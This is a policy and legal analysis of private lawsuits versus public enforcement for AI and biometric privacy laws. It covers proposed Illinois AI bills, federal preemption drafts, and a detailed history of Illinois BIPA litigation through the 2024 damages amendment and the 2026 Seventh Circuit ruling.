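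Agencies can cause confusion too. Brennan blames a 2015 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission for a rise in telephone suits, from 2,127 in the 17 months before it to 3,121 in the 17 months after. A federal appeals court later struck down important parts of that ruling. NetChoice also objected to public enforcement under SB 316, which would have let State's Attorneys, the local prosecutors, enforce the law alongside private plaintiffs. Its argument therefore supports a single enforcer more than public enforcement in general.

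One clear advantage of a single office is that it can tell companies what it will accept before anyone sues. Illinois employers waited eleven years after BIPA passed for the state's highest court to decide who could sue under it.

A government office can also investigate before it accuses anyone, whereas private lawyers, in Goldberg and Hansen's words, "sue first and ask questions later." They think this matters especially for AI, where the fault may lie with the developer, the business that deployed the model or the person using it. An investigator can find out who is at fault and choose a response that fits, sometimes only an order to fix the problem. They report that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in 2021 that companies had come into compliance in 75 percent of the cases in which his office sent a cure notice under the state's privacy law. Brennan cites a warning letter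 that the Federal Trade Commission sent to the operator of three dating apps that were collecting children's data. The commission imposed no fine, but the major app stores removed the apps.

The 75 percent figure covers only companies that the office had already caught, so it doesn't measure how many others broke the law. A company that expects a warning before any penalty also has less reason to comply in advance. Brown and Scott reject the idea that cure periods are free passes, because companies take formal notices seriously. That may well be true, but it concerns what companies do after receiving a notice, and fixing a violation then cannot undo a death or a serious injury.

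How much weight discretion deserves depends on how many cases the office can handle. As evidence that agencies are active, Brennan cites 485 medical data breaches that federal officials were investigating in June 2019. That is a large caseload, but the figure doesn't show how many of the investigations changed anything. ITIF's *Equifax Settlement Previews Likely Outcome if Congress Creates a Data Privacy Law* discusses a federal privacy bill that would have required people to notify regulators before suing and blocked their suits if a regulator took the case. It concludes that the remaining suits would probably be meritless. That follows only if regulators take every good case, which Scholz and Keller say they lack the resources to do.

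### Candor and new products

The threat of suits may also make companies more cautious than the public would want. Brown and Scott argue that companies may hold back a useful product if a single suit, even a meritless one, could ruin them. Brennan cites face-recognition products that Google and Sony did not offer in Illinois.

NetChoice adds that liability can discourage spending on safety. SB 316 would have left existing product liability claims in place, and NetChoice argued that a company investing in safety would then face the same legal risk as one that did nothing. This is hard to accept even under strict liability, since a company with a safer chatbot should injure fewer people and so face fewer lawsuits.

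NetChoice has a better point about harms that nobody could have predicted. In testimony against HB 5044, the Illinois bill modeled on EPIC's proposal, NetChoice (2026) argued that AI differs from a defective brake pad because a developer cannot fully predict what a model will produce. If no precaution would reduce a risk, liability for it works like a tax on the product. Supporters of strict liability can reply that this tax is useful because it makes the developer consider the risk when deciding whether to release the product.

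The argument about candor applies most directly to frontier-model laws. A developer violates SB 315 if it departs from its own published safety framework, so every specific promise gives it another way to violate the law. If private plaintiffs could sue over each departure, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less and write more vaguely. They might also want incident reports to disclose only what the law requires, since a frank report could become evidence in a class action.

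Public penalties create some of the same incentive, though with less money at stake. An injured person who brings an ordinary negligence claim can already demand a developer's internal documents. A legislature could also let people sue but bar plaintiffs from using incident reports as evidence. Neither NetChoice nor the Institute measures how much private suits would reduce candor, so this remains a plausible prediction with little evidence.

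The opponents also disagree about which claims injured people should keep. Goldberg and Hansen say new rights are unnecessary because people can already sue over AI injuries under existing law. NetChoice opposed SB 316 partly because the bill would have preserved some of that existing law. If a legislature followed both, a person injured by a chatbot could still sue for fraud or negligence, but not under the new statute and perhaps not for a defective product.

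### Where the money goes

The Institute's figures on lawyers' fees come mostly from suits over phone calls and texts. Brennan reports that between 4 and 8 percent of class members typically claim their share of a settlement, and that courts routinely award the lawyers 25 to 30 percent of the fund. Walgreens settled one case for $11 million. About 2.5 percent of the class filed claims, and each claimant received $21.83 after fees, although the law allows up to $1,500 per call or text.

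These figures are rough. Brennan takes the claim rates from a few court opinions, in which one judge called 7.7 percent "higher than average" and another thought 20 percent relatively high. The fee range comes from the Institute's own 2017 study. Both describe class settlements from before mid-2019, so they leave out suits that failed and suits that individuals settled on their own.

A low claim rate also does not reduce what the company pays. Most of these settlements set up a fixed fund that claimants divide, so when fewer people claim, each gets more. Deterrence depends on the size of the fund. As for compensation, a class whose lawyers take 30 percent still keeps most of the money, while a penalty under SB 315 gives victims nothing.

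ITIF makes a similar argument about the Equifax breach, the case Keller cites in favor of private suits. It says that, judging by social media posts, most people received checks of $5 or $12, while lawyers collected $77.5 million in fees. But ITIF also describes the $425 million consumer fund as part of a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, so the checks were small even though a public enforcer was involved.

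ITIF also estimates that a broad private right of action in a federal privacy law could cost up to $2.7 billion a year in duplicative enforcement. Its much larger estimate, in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, exceeds $1 trillion over ten years. That is what 50 different state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses, including compliance and lost productivity, so it is a poor measure of the cost of lawsuits.

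More troubling, a settlement may leave seriously injured people worse off. Goldberg and Hansen point out that a class settlement can extinguish the claim of someone with a real injury in return for a modest payment. The lawyers may prefer a quick fee to years of work on that person's behalf. Judges have to approve class settlements, and members of a damages class can usually opt out, but someone who never reads the notice will not. For a family harmed by a chatbot, losing the right to sue would matter far more than the size of the average payment.

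### Preemption proposals in Congress

Many of the same groups want Congress to set a national standard that would preempt, or override, state rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. As DLA Piper explains in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), "development" means what a developer does before deploying a model.

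The draft would have little immediate effect on private suits. It would probably displace the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the public cannot sue under those laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says common-law remedies, laws of general applicability and laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive. An injured person could therefore still sue for negligence. DLA Piper also expects companion-chatbot laws to be unaffected.

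The larger effect would be on laws that states have not yet passed. For three years, no state would be able to give people a right to sue under a statute aimed at how developers build and test their models. New Jersey's A5607 would be a harder case because it regulates chatbots already in use, but a plaintiff might blame an injury on how the developer trained the model. The developer could then argue that federal law bars that part of the claim.

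In place of the state frontier-model laws, the draft would set federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The U.S. attorney general would enforce them, as would state attorneys general in some circumstances. Workers who suffered retaliation for reporting violations would be entitled to reinstatement, double back pay and lawyers' fees. But Trahan's office says the licensed auditors who check developers' compliance would be immune from claims over losses from a model they had audited, so an injured person could not sue an auditor who had missed an obvious danger.

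Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the draft, calling preempting state laws a "generational mistake," Roll Call reports. NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime." The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A Senate proposal takes a very different approach to liability. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* says that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, including for psychological anguish, and could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability.

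Without waiting for Congress to limit state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then and contends that no president or agency can erase these laws.

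Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced their bill when they released the draft, and Congress had not enacted a preemption law by early December 2026. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but no quick path to a law. After the Democratic victory in the November midterms, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicted that the patchwork of state laws would continue for now, though the new Congress might produce a federal standard.

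## Who sued under the Illinois biometric law, and over what

Business groups often cite BIPA as an example of what goes wrong when individuals can sue. Several researchers have counted the suits, so it is possible to check roughly whether most were nuisance suits.

The law grew out of the 2007 bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay in grocery stores and gas stations by scanning a finger. A court later approved the sale of the company's database, which held fingerprint data from thousands of Illinois residents. Representative Kathleen Ryg told the Illinois House that customers were wondering what would happen to their information. The House passed the bill 113 to 0 without debate, according to *BIPA's Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses*, a paper by Littler, a law firm that represents employers.

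The act requires a company to give written notice of why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and to get consent through a signed release. The company must also publish a policy on when it will delete the data. It must store the data with reasonable care and may not sell it. Government agencies and many financial institutions are exempt.

Plaintiffs filed only about two suits a year from 2008 through 2016, according to *DMCAR Trend #4*, a review by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies. In 2015, four class actions against Facebook and one against the photo service Shutterfly probably made the law better known, as Harger (2023) suggests in *Who Benefits from BIPA?* Filings began to rise in 2017, but it was still unclear whether a plaintiff had to show harm.

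### Rosenbach v. Six Flags

The case that settled the question began in 2014, when Alexander Rosenbach, who was 14, visited the Six Flags Great America amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois, on a school trip. His mother, Stacy, had bought him a season pass online, but he had to scan his thumb at a security checkpoint to collect it. When he got home she asked for the paperwork, and he said there was none because the park did "it all by fingerprint now." According to the complaint, the park had not told either of them in writing why it was collecting the print or how long it would keep it, and neither had signed a release. The company kept Alexander's print even though he never went back.

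Alexander's mother sued on behalf of him and everyone in the same position. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused his print. An appellate court held that a person who alleges only a "technical violation" is not "aggrieved" and so cannot sue. It added that the injury need not be financial. Another Illinois appellate court rejected the same argument in a different case. In January 2019, all seven justices of the Illinois Supreme Court sided with the Rosenbachs in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019).

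The court relied mainly on the settled legal meaning of "aggrieved." In 1913 it had defined the word to include "a denial of some personal or property right," and modern dictionaries defined it similarly. It also compared BIPA with two other Illinois statutes. The consumer fraud act requires actual damage, so the legislature knew how to impose that condition when it wanted to. The AIDS Confidentiality Act uses nearly the same words as BIPA to give an "aggrieved" person the right to sue, and a court had allowed recovery under it without proof of damage. In the justices' view, BIPA gives people the right to control their biometric data, and a company that skips the notice and the release denies them that right, which is a "real and significant" injury.

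The court settled who may sue, but it did not decide whether Six Flags had broken the law. It took the facts from the complaint, and the company did not contest the violations for the purposes of the appeal.

The ruling greatly increased what a case might be worth to a lawyer. In the earlier example of a warehouse that scanned 800 workers without consent, a lawyer who had to prove an injury for each worker might be left with one or two claims worth $1,000 each. After *Rosenbach*, the lawyer could seek the full $800,000, and a one-third fee on that amount would be about $267,000.

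### Workers, consumers and gaps in the data

The larger of the two main datasets comes from Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm. For *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) had reviewers read the records of 909 BIPA class actions that plaintiffs filed or companies moved to federal court between January 2015 and September 2024. The reviewers noted the type of data, the defendant's industry and whether the plaintiff was a worker or a consumer. Federal filings rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020.

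Workers brought 58 percent of these cases and consumers 42 percent. Of all the cases, 52 percent involved fingerprints and 40 percent involved face geometry, the measurements that software takes from a face. Fingerprints, usually from time clocks, came up in 83 percent of the workers' cases. Faces came up in 84 percent of the consumers' cases, for example in tools that show shoppers how glasses or makeup would look on them.

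Many defendants were ordinary businesses. Manufacturing and retail accounted for 44 percent of the cases. Of the 240 manufacturing cases, 100 were in computer equipment, mostly against suppliers of biometric technology. The rest included cases against makers of baked goods and aerospace parts.

Harger, an economist at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also looked at state courts. In November 2022 she found 296 federal and 381 state cases in the legal database Westlaw, and reported that 88 percent concerned biometric timekeeping at work. About 40 percent of all the suits were against companies based in Illinois.

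Much of the gap between 58 and 88 percent probably comes from the rules on which court hears a case. Plaintiffs usually sued in state court. Under federal law, a company can generally move a class action to federal court if the class has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake and at least one member is from a different state than a defendant. A suit by Illinois workers against an Illinois employer often doesn't meet the last condition, so many time-clock cases stayed in state court. Suits over a national photo app were easier to move to federal court.

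Companies also had a tactical reason to move suits to federal court, where standing rules are stricter and they could argue that the plaintiff lacked standing. A judge who agreed might end the suit or send it back to state court, where *Rosenbach* applied. A researcher who counts filings in both systems can therefore count the same dispute twice.

Harger's figure of 88 percent for timekeeping cases is probably too high. She calculated it before removing duplicates, and she also reports 121 separate consumer cases, which are 18 percent of the 677 total and leave at most 82 percent for timekeeping.

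Most of the cases in two smaller collections came from the workplace. Edgeworth Economics, another consulting firm, collected more than 100 settlements reached since *Rosenbach*, and 78 percent of them involved workplace claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* (2024). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes mass surveillance, summarizes 182 suits in its *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Litigation Tracker*, and employees sued their employers in more than 100 of them.

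| Source | Producer | Cases covered | Workplace share | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fensom and colleagues | Economic consultants | 909 federal class actions, 2015 to September 2024 | 58% | Cases that stayed in state court; outcomes |
| Harger | Technology industry group | 677 state and federal cases, found in November 2022 | 88% as reported | Many state cases; private settlements |
| Bloomberg Law | Economic consultants | More than 100 settlements since January 2019 | 78% | Suits that failed or were still pending |
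| S.T.O.P. | Anti-surveillance group | 182 suits | More than 55% | Most of the suits filed |

All of these collections are incomplete. The Institute for Legal Reform's *A Bad Match* (2021) counted more than 900 BIPA cases, while Harger's search a year later found 677. For 2018, she found nine suits in state and federal courts combined, while Fensom and colleagues found 12 in federal court alone. By 2024, plaintiffs were filing 427 suits a year in Illinois state and federal courts, according to the news site Legal Newsline, but filings fell sharply after a change in the law limited damages.

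Still, the sources agree that workers brought most of the suits. Fensom and colleagues suggest one reason is that people may be more inclined to challenge a technology they cannot avoid. A shopper can usually decline a face scan, while an employee may have no other way to clock in.

### How the suits ended

Very few BIPA suits reached a jury. *What to Expect When You're Expecting a Biometric Class Action* (2022), by the law firm Bradley, which reviewed 15 settlements, reports that nearly all cases end in a settlement or a successful dispositive motion, which asks a judge to decide the case without a trial.

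The number of cases that end each way is much less certain. Of the 182 suits in the S.T.O.P. tracker, 86 were still pending, 23 had settled, and 47 had been dismissed without a known settlement. Judges granted the company's motion to dismiss in 35 of those 47, and in the other 12 the plaintiff dropped the case or both sides agreed to end it. By this count, settlements made up about a third of the 70 suits that had settled or been dismissed.

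A dismissed claim may still have had merit. Judges dismissed 35 cases at the company's request, 27 of them "without prejudice," which generally leaves the plaintiff free to file again. Harger found that about 57 percent of her 121 consumer cases ended in dismissal, but she notes that some of these may have been private settlements. Court records usually do not show whether the company paid.

As of April 2024, only one BIPA case had gone to a verdict. In October 2022 a federal jury found that BNSF Railway had committed 45,600 violations, one for each person who had to register fingerprints at its facilities. The judge later threw out the $228 million award and ordered a new trial, but only to determine damages, according to Gen Re's *Biometric Information Privacy Statutes Claims and Litigation Update*, so the finding that BNSF had broken the law stood. The company settled for $75 million,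 or about $1,640 per person before lawyers' fees.

### What plaintiffs and their lawyers received

Workers generally received more per person in settlements than consumers. In Edgeworth's data, the median settlement was $900 per class member in workplace cases and $207 in other cases. Workplace classes were also far smaller, with a median of 777 people compared with 63,450 in other cases. About 38 percent of workplace settlements exceeded $1,000 per person, the statutory damages for one negligent violation.

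Harger's better-known figures cover only eight consumer settlements. Claimants received $506 on average, while each law firm averaged $11.5 million per case. Four firms made more than $30 million each. Harger concludes that plaintiffs' law firms appear to have benefited most from the consumer cases.

This comparison makes the division of the money look more lopsided than it was, because it sets one claimant beside a firm that may represent more than a million people. Harger reports that lawyers typically receive 20 to 40 percent of the fund, which leaves most of it for the class after administrative costs. The eight settlements are also unusual. Facebook's $650 million settlement makes up roughly 70 percent of their total, which is just over $900 million. None of the eight is a timekeeping case, although Harger says the great majority of cases were.

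Payments per person depend heavily on whether the count includes the whole class or only the people who filed claims. Littler lists a settlement that paid $7 per class member and $2,362,500 to the lawyers. This appears to be the Shutterfly settlement, in which the company agreed to pay $6.75 million to a class of 950,000, or about $7 each. Harger, who counts only people who filed claims, found that consumers received between $106 and $2,281 each. The $7 figure is a fair measure of what the company paid for each person whose face it had allegedly scanned, but not of what a typical claimant received.

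The litigation was concentrated in a few law firms. CALA-IL, a group that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, found that two firms each had about 11 percent of the active suits in federal court and the Chicago area. A firm that has sued one employer over a time clock can reuse much of the complaint against the next, which makes both weak and strong claims cheaper to bring. Repeated complaints are also what one would expect if many employers had made the same mistake.

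### Were these nuisance suits?

A nuisance suit rests on a weak claim. The most direct test would be to count the defendants that had proper releases on file, but neither Fensom and colleagues nor Harger recorded this. The allegations provide some indirect evidence. According to S.T.O.P., nearly all the complaints alleged that a company had collected biometric data without the required notice, written release and public retention policy. A worker usually knows whether she signed something before her first scan, and anyone can check whether her employer has published a policy, so her lawyer can find out a good deal about the claim before filing it.

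Companies had some defenses. Littler argues that time clocks don't store fingerprints, but convert each scan into an encrypted string of numbers that nobody could realistically turn back into a print. But BIPA also covers information "based on" a fingerprint if a company uses it to identify someone, however the company converts or stores it. In *Rosenbach*, nobody disputed that the act covered both Alexander's thumbprint and the electronic version. Littler's argument is better evidence that time clocks are safe than that they are legal.

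Settlement amounts also suggest that many claims were strong. At $900 per person, a class of 777 workers would receive about $700,000. That is well above the $300,000 assumed earlier as the cost of a full defense, and 90 percent of what the workers could claim at the rate for negligent violations. A company would not pay so much if it expected to win and risked only damages at that rate.

Many companies could have owed more than $1,000 per worker. The sum for a reckless violation is $5,000, and until 2024 a company also risked having to pay for every scan. A 9 percent chance of owing $10,000 per worker has the same expected cost, $900, as a 90 percent chance of owing $1,000. It is therefore impossible to tell from the settlements alone how likely companies thought they were to lose.

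Some classes of workers at small employers had fewer than 100 members, so their claims came to less than $100,000 at the rate for negligent violations. If a full defense costs $300,000, even an employer that had obtained every release would save money by settling. Some of the small settlements may well have been nuisance settlements, but the published data cannot show how many.

Some suits were weak. Illinois residents sued several technology companies over a set of photos IBM had assembled for face recognition work. The plaintiffs did not allege that these companies had dealt with them directly, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all won without a trial, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Judges have also dismissed suits against businesses that only supplied scanning technology or cloud services. These cases cost the defendants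 money, but the companies that won did not pay a nuisance settlement.

The evidence that plaintiffs suffered no further harm is stronger. Gen Re, a reinsurance company, quotes a statement that in more than 1,700 cases since 2019, no plaintiff alleged a data breach or identity theft. Littler knows of no case in which actual damages were at issue. Both firms have clients who would benefit from fewer suits, but S.T.O.P., which has the opposite sympathies, describes the complaints similarly. Most BIPA suits were therefore probably over real violations of the law that caused no further harm, though an unknown number were nuisance suits.

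### Suing before anyone gets hurt

Supporters of BIPA make the usual argument for allowing suits without an injury, that a rule should apply before someone gets hurt. They think it fits biometric data especially well because nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint. The Illinois Supreme Court reasoned in *Rosenbach* that making people wait for an injury before suing would defeat the purpose of a law meant to prevent one. It added that compliance should not be difficult and that its cost was likely to be insignificant compared with the harm careless handling could cause.

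Twenty-one current and former Illinois legislators made a similar argument in a brief they asked the court to accept, the *Motion of Bipartisan Group of Current and Former Members* (2018). They wrote that BIPA permits private enforcement "before anything bad happens to an individual." They contrasted it with the state's data-breach law, which covers what companies must do after information has leaked and lets people recover only actual damages. They argued that the legislature wanted BIPA to prevent harm and the data-breach law to deal with its consequences.

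The group included Ryg, who sponsored BIPA in the House, and two co-sponsors. But they wrote ten years after the vote, to support one side in a lawsuit, and the court did not list their brief among those it had allowed. The brief is better evidence of what these legislators wanted in 2018 than of what the whole legislature intended in 2008.

BIPA can also penalize violations that do not make a leak any more likely, which is a practical objection to the argument from prevention. The law lets an employer make signing a release a condition of employment. Suppose two warehouses use the same time clock and store the same data in the same way, but only one has its workers sign a release. The data is equally safe in both, and many of the workers who signed probably felt they had no choice. The warehouse without signed releases could still owe each worker $1,000.

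Still, the notice can be useful to someone who cannot refuse. She learns from it that the data exists, what it is for and how long the company may keep it. Otherwise, she may not know there is anything to ask the company to delete. The duty to publish a retention policy is easier to defend as a safety measure, because a company that deletes old fingerprints has fewer to lose in a breach or sell in a bankruptcy.

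### Were time clocks what the legislature feared?

Employers say the suits have strayed from the law's purpose. Littler, a defense firm, says lawmakers were worried about a failed company selling customers' fingerprints to strangers, and plaintiffs' lawyers then used the law against employers who wanted accurate payrolls. An employer might scan fingers to stop one worker from clocking in for another, with no plan to sell the data. Hinshaw & Culbertson, another defense firm, writes in its *Employers Guide to the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* that legislators "did not specifically anticipate" the growing use of biometric time clocks by hourly workers.

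This is a plausible account of what prompted the bill, since Ryg's speech was about shoppers and nobody in the House mentioned employers. But the act's definition of a written release, in the Illinois General Assembly's official version, includes "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment." Whoever drafted that phrase must have expected some employers to collect biometric data, though the drafters may not have foreseen how common time clocks would become or how much the suits would cost.

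Legislators also had a chance to exempt employers after the suits began. A 2018 bill, SB 3053, would have exempted companies that used biometric data only for employment, human resources, fraud prevention or security. It would also have exempted any company that did not sell or otherwise profit from the data, a category that includes many businesses besides employers. The bill failed on January 9, 2019, about two weeks before the *Rosenbach* decision. Bills fail for many reasons, so this does not prove that lawmakers approved of the time-clock suits, but they had at least considered a way to stop most of them.

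Some suits were much closer to the original fear. In the S.T.O.P. tracker, 35 of the 182 cases were against apps, photo services and other technology companies that had allegedly scanned people's faces to make money or improve face recognition software. They include suits against Clearview, which built a face recognition database. Most plaintiffs in these cases could not show a financial loss either. Requiring proof of harm beyond the violation itself would have blocked most of these suits, along with those over time clocks. The act provides no other means of enforcement, so most companies that ignored it would have faced no penalty under it.

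## The dispute over how to count damages

BIPA lets a winning plaintiff recover $1,000 or $5,000 "for each violation," but for sixteen years the act did not define a violation. A company that scans a worker's finger every day without consent might have committed one violation or thousands. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleges that the Union Pacific railroad scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its facilities. If the railroad acted intentionally or recklessly, he can claim about $7.5 million if courts treat each scan as a violation, or $5,000 if they allow one violation per person.

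The gap is just as wide for a whole workforce. The table shows the most a firm could owe for scanning 500 workers 1,500 times each.

| | One worker, negligent | One worker, reckless | 500 workers, negligent | 500 workers, reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan counts | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $750 million | $3.75 billion |
| Each person counts once | $1,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

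In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans. Courts still have not fully settled whether that limit covers suits already pending at the time.

### The verdict against BNSF

Counting one violation per person can also produce very large damages when the group is large. In *Rogers v. BNSF* (2022), a case about a gate system that identified truck drivers by their fingerprints, the judge multiplied 45,600 violations, one per person, by the $5,000 rate to reach $228 million. If the court had counted scans instead, and each driver had been scanned only ten times, the total would have been $2.28 billion.

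Both sides then asked the judge to change the judgment or hold a new trial. Before the judge ruled, the Illinois Supreme Court remarked in another case that damages under BIPA are discretionary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* (2024). The BNSF judge concluded that the railroad was entitled to have a jury set the amount. BNSF then settled for $75 million, about a third of the original award.

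### A claim for every scan

The other case began as an argument over whether the plaintiff had sued too late. Latrina Cothron had worked for the restaurant chain White Castle since 2004 and had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. An outside vendor checked each scan. She alleged that White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, about ten years after BIPA became law. White Castle replied that her only claim arose with her first scan after the act took effect in 2008, so her time to sue had run out. Cothron argued that every scan gave her a new claim, so she could still sue over the recent ones.

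The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, found both readings reasonable and asked the Illinois Supreme Court to choose. While that request was pending, the state court ruled in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* on February 2, 2023, that plaintiffs have five years to sue on any BIPA claim (Dykema, *BIPA Claims Accrue at Each Scan or Transmission, per Illinois Supreme Court*, 2023). On White Castle's reading, Cothron's five years to sue would have ended in 2013.

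Two weeks after *Tims*, four of the seven Illinois Supreme Court justices sided with Cothron in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), relying mostly on the words of the act. White Castle argued that a company can "collect" or "capture" a fingerprint only once, because after that the company already has it. But the scanner had to read Cothron's finger again each time to compare it with the stored copy, and the majority considered each new reading a capture. The act also requires a company to state in writing how long it will collect the data, which suggested to the majority that collection can happen more than once.

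White Castle also relied on the rule that a company may not collect biometric data "unless it first" gives notice and gets consent. The majority read "first" as specifying when the company must get consent, not which scan the rule covers.

White Castle's own account of the dates also weakened its argument. It said Cothron's claim arose in 2008, with her first scan after the act took effect, but it had put her print in its database years earlier. That scan was therefore a routine check against the stored copy. It could have given her a claim only if routine checks count as collecting or capturing, as Cothron argued.

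The majority treated disclosure the same way. White Castle argued that it could disclose a fingerprint to its vendor only once, because the vendor already knew it after that. The majority answered that "disclose" can also mean to expose something to view, which can happen repeatedly, and that the act also covers companies that "otherwise disseminate" the data.

White Castle warned that a class of up to 9,500 current and former employees could claim more than $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or some 360 violations each at $5,000 per violation. The majority replied that a court must apply clear wording even when the results are harsh or absurd, and that the legislature intended the prospect of large awards to make companies comply. It also quoted the Seventh Circuit's concern that a company would have little reason to start complying if later violations cost it nothing.

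Locke Lord's *BIPA Claims Accrue with Each Scan* (2023) describes the combined effect of *Rosenbach*, *Tims* and *Cothron*. A plaintiff did not have to show any injury, could sue over every scan in the previous five years, and could seek at least $1,000 for each. A worker whose time clock takes 500 scans a year would have 1,500 scans after three years, all within the five-year limit.

### The dissent

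Justice Overstreet, writing for the three dissenters, argued that White Castle obtained Cothron's print once and afterward only compared her finger with the stored copy. In his view, she lost control of the print at the first scan, and the second caused no further loss. He reasoned similarly about disclosure, saying that a person can tell someone her middle name repeatedly but can disclose it to him only once.

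He also thought the majority's rule would have perverse effects. If damages grow with every scan, a worker who knows about the violation gains by waiting to sue. An employer that deliberately sold a worker's fingerprint to a stranger would owe $5,000, while one that used it to unlock her computer could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much (1,500 times in Clay's case).

The majority seems to describe the machine more accurately, since it reads the finger again each time, but the dissenters better describe the harm. The two views could have been compatible if the act had forbidden every scan without consent but awarded damages once per person, which is roughly what the legislature later chose.

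The majority had a point about incentives for companies that had already broken the law. A firm that has scanned all 500 of its workers without consent owes up to $2.5 million under a per-person rule, and asking them for consent next year would not reduce that. But the firm would owe up to $5,000 more for each new worker it scanned without a release. Overstreet pointed out that a court could also order the firm to comply. He added that White Castle might owe between $19 million and $95 million even if each employee had only one claim for collection and one for disclosure, which is a strong incentive to get signed releases.

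### Discretion and the pressure to settle

The majority softened its ruling by saying that damages appeared to be discretionary, because the act lists what a winning party "may" recover. They wrote that a trial court could choose an amount that compensates the class and deters future violations without destroying the business. They also suggested that the legislature review the concern about excessive awards and make its intent clear.

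Courts' discretion over damages does little to help a company decide whether to settle. The court offered no formula, so the firm with 500 workers could face any award up to $3.75 billion. Even a 1 percent chance of an award a tenth that size has an expected cost of $3.75 million, more than the firm's maximum liability under a per-person rule.

White Castle eventually settled for $968 per class member, or roughly $10 million, less than a thousandth of its own $17 billion estimate. The threat of per-scan damages may still have raised the settlement, because a company that risked only $1,000 per person would rarely agree to pay $968. But White Castle could also have owed $5,000 per person for a single reckless violation, so it is unclear from the settlement how much the per-scan threat added.

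Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* (2026) reports that after *Cothron*, plaintiffs' lawyers often used the prospect of "annihilative" damages to raise their settlement demands, especially as a trial or a ruling on whether to allow a class action approached. The firm defends companies in these suits, but one would expect any competent negotiator to use this tactic. The paper also reports that many plaintiffs sued alone. One worker with 1,500 scans could claim up to $7.5 million, so a lawyer could build a substantial case without a class.

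### One recovery per person

The legislature acted on the court's suggestion in less than a year and a half, and Governor Pritzker signed the amendment on August 2, 2024. The amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method and sets the parallel limit for disclosure. It also lets workers sign the release electronically, which makes compliance easier for employers that hire online.

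The new rule reduces the maximum damages for collection from $7.5 million to $5,000 in Clay's case, and from $3.75 billion to $2.5 million for the 500-worker firm. It leaves some questions about counting open. The limit applies per person and per method, as ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* (2026) notes, so an employer that scans a worker's finger at the time clock and her face at the door may owe her damages for each.

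A company can also break several of the act's requirements with one machine. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a federal judge in an early ruling on the amendment thought a worker could recover once for the lack of consent, once for disclosure and once for the missing retention policy, for a total of $15,000. For 500 workers, that would be $7.5 million. The judge later withdrew the ruling for another reason, so it is weak authority on this point.

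### Suits already in court

The amendment did not state whether it covered pending suits. Under Illinois's general statute for such gaps, changes to people's rights and duties apply only to the future, while procedural changes also apply to pending cases. Illinois courts usually treat a change in the remedy as procedural. Judges therefore had to decide whether reducing 1,500 recoveries to one changed a worker's rights or only the remedy.

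Federal trial judges in Illinois disagreed over whether the amendment applied to pending suits. Judge Elaine Bucklo applied it to one on November 13, 2024, in *Gregg v. Central Transport*. McGuireWoods' *Illinois Courts Consider Retroactivity of Amendment to Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2024) noted that at least one Illinois court had already rejected that approach. Nine days after Bucklo's ruling, Judge Georgia Alexakis took the opposite view in another case, reasoning that whether someone has been "injured just once or injured more than a thousand times" is a matter of substance. Bucklo reversed her ruling in March 2025. The following month she again declined to apply the amendment in *Willis v. Universal Intermodal Services*, as Alexakis did in Clay's case.

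All three cases reached the appeals court before trial, according to *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026). In *Willis*, a proposed class action, the trial court acknowledged that per-scan damages might put the employers out of business. During the February 2026 argument, one appeals judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change" (Law360, *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*).

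In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, decided April 1, 2026, a three-judge Seventh Circuit panel unanimously reversed all three rulings. Chief Judge Brennan reasoned that the legislature had changed only section 20, which covers damages, and left alone section 15, which sets out what companies must do. The new text limits a person to one "recovery," a term for remedies, and does not change whether a company needs consent or when a worker may sue.

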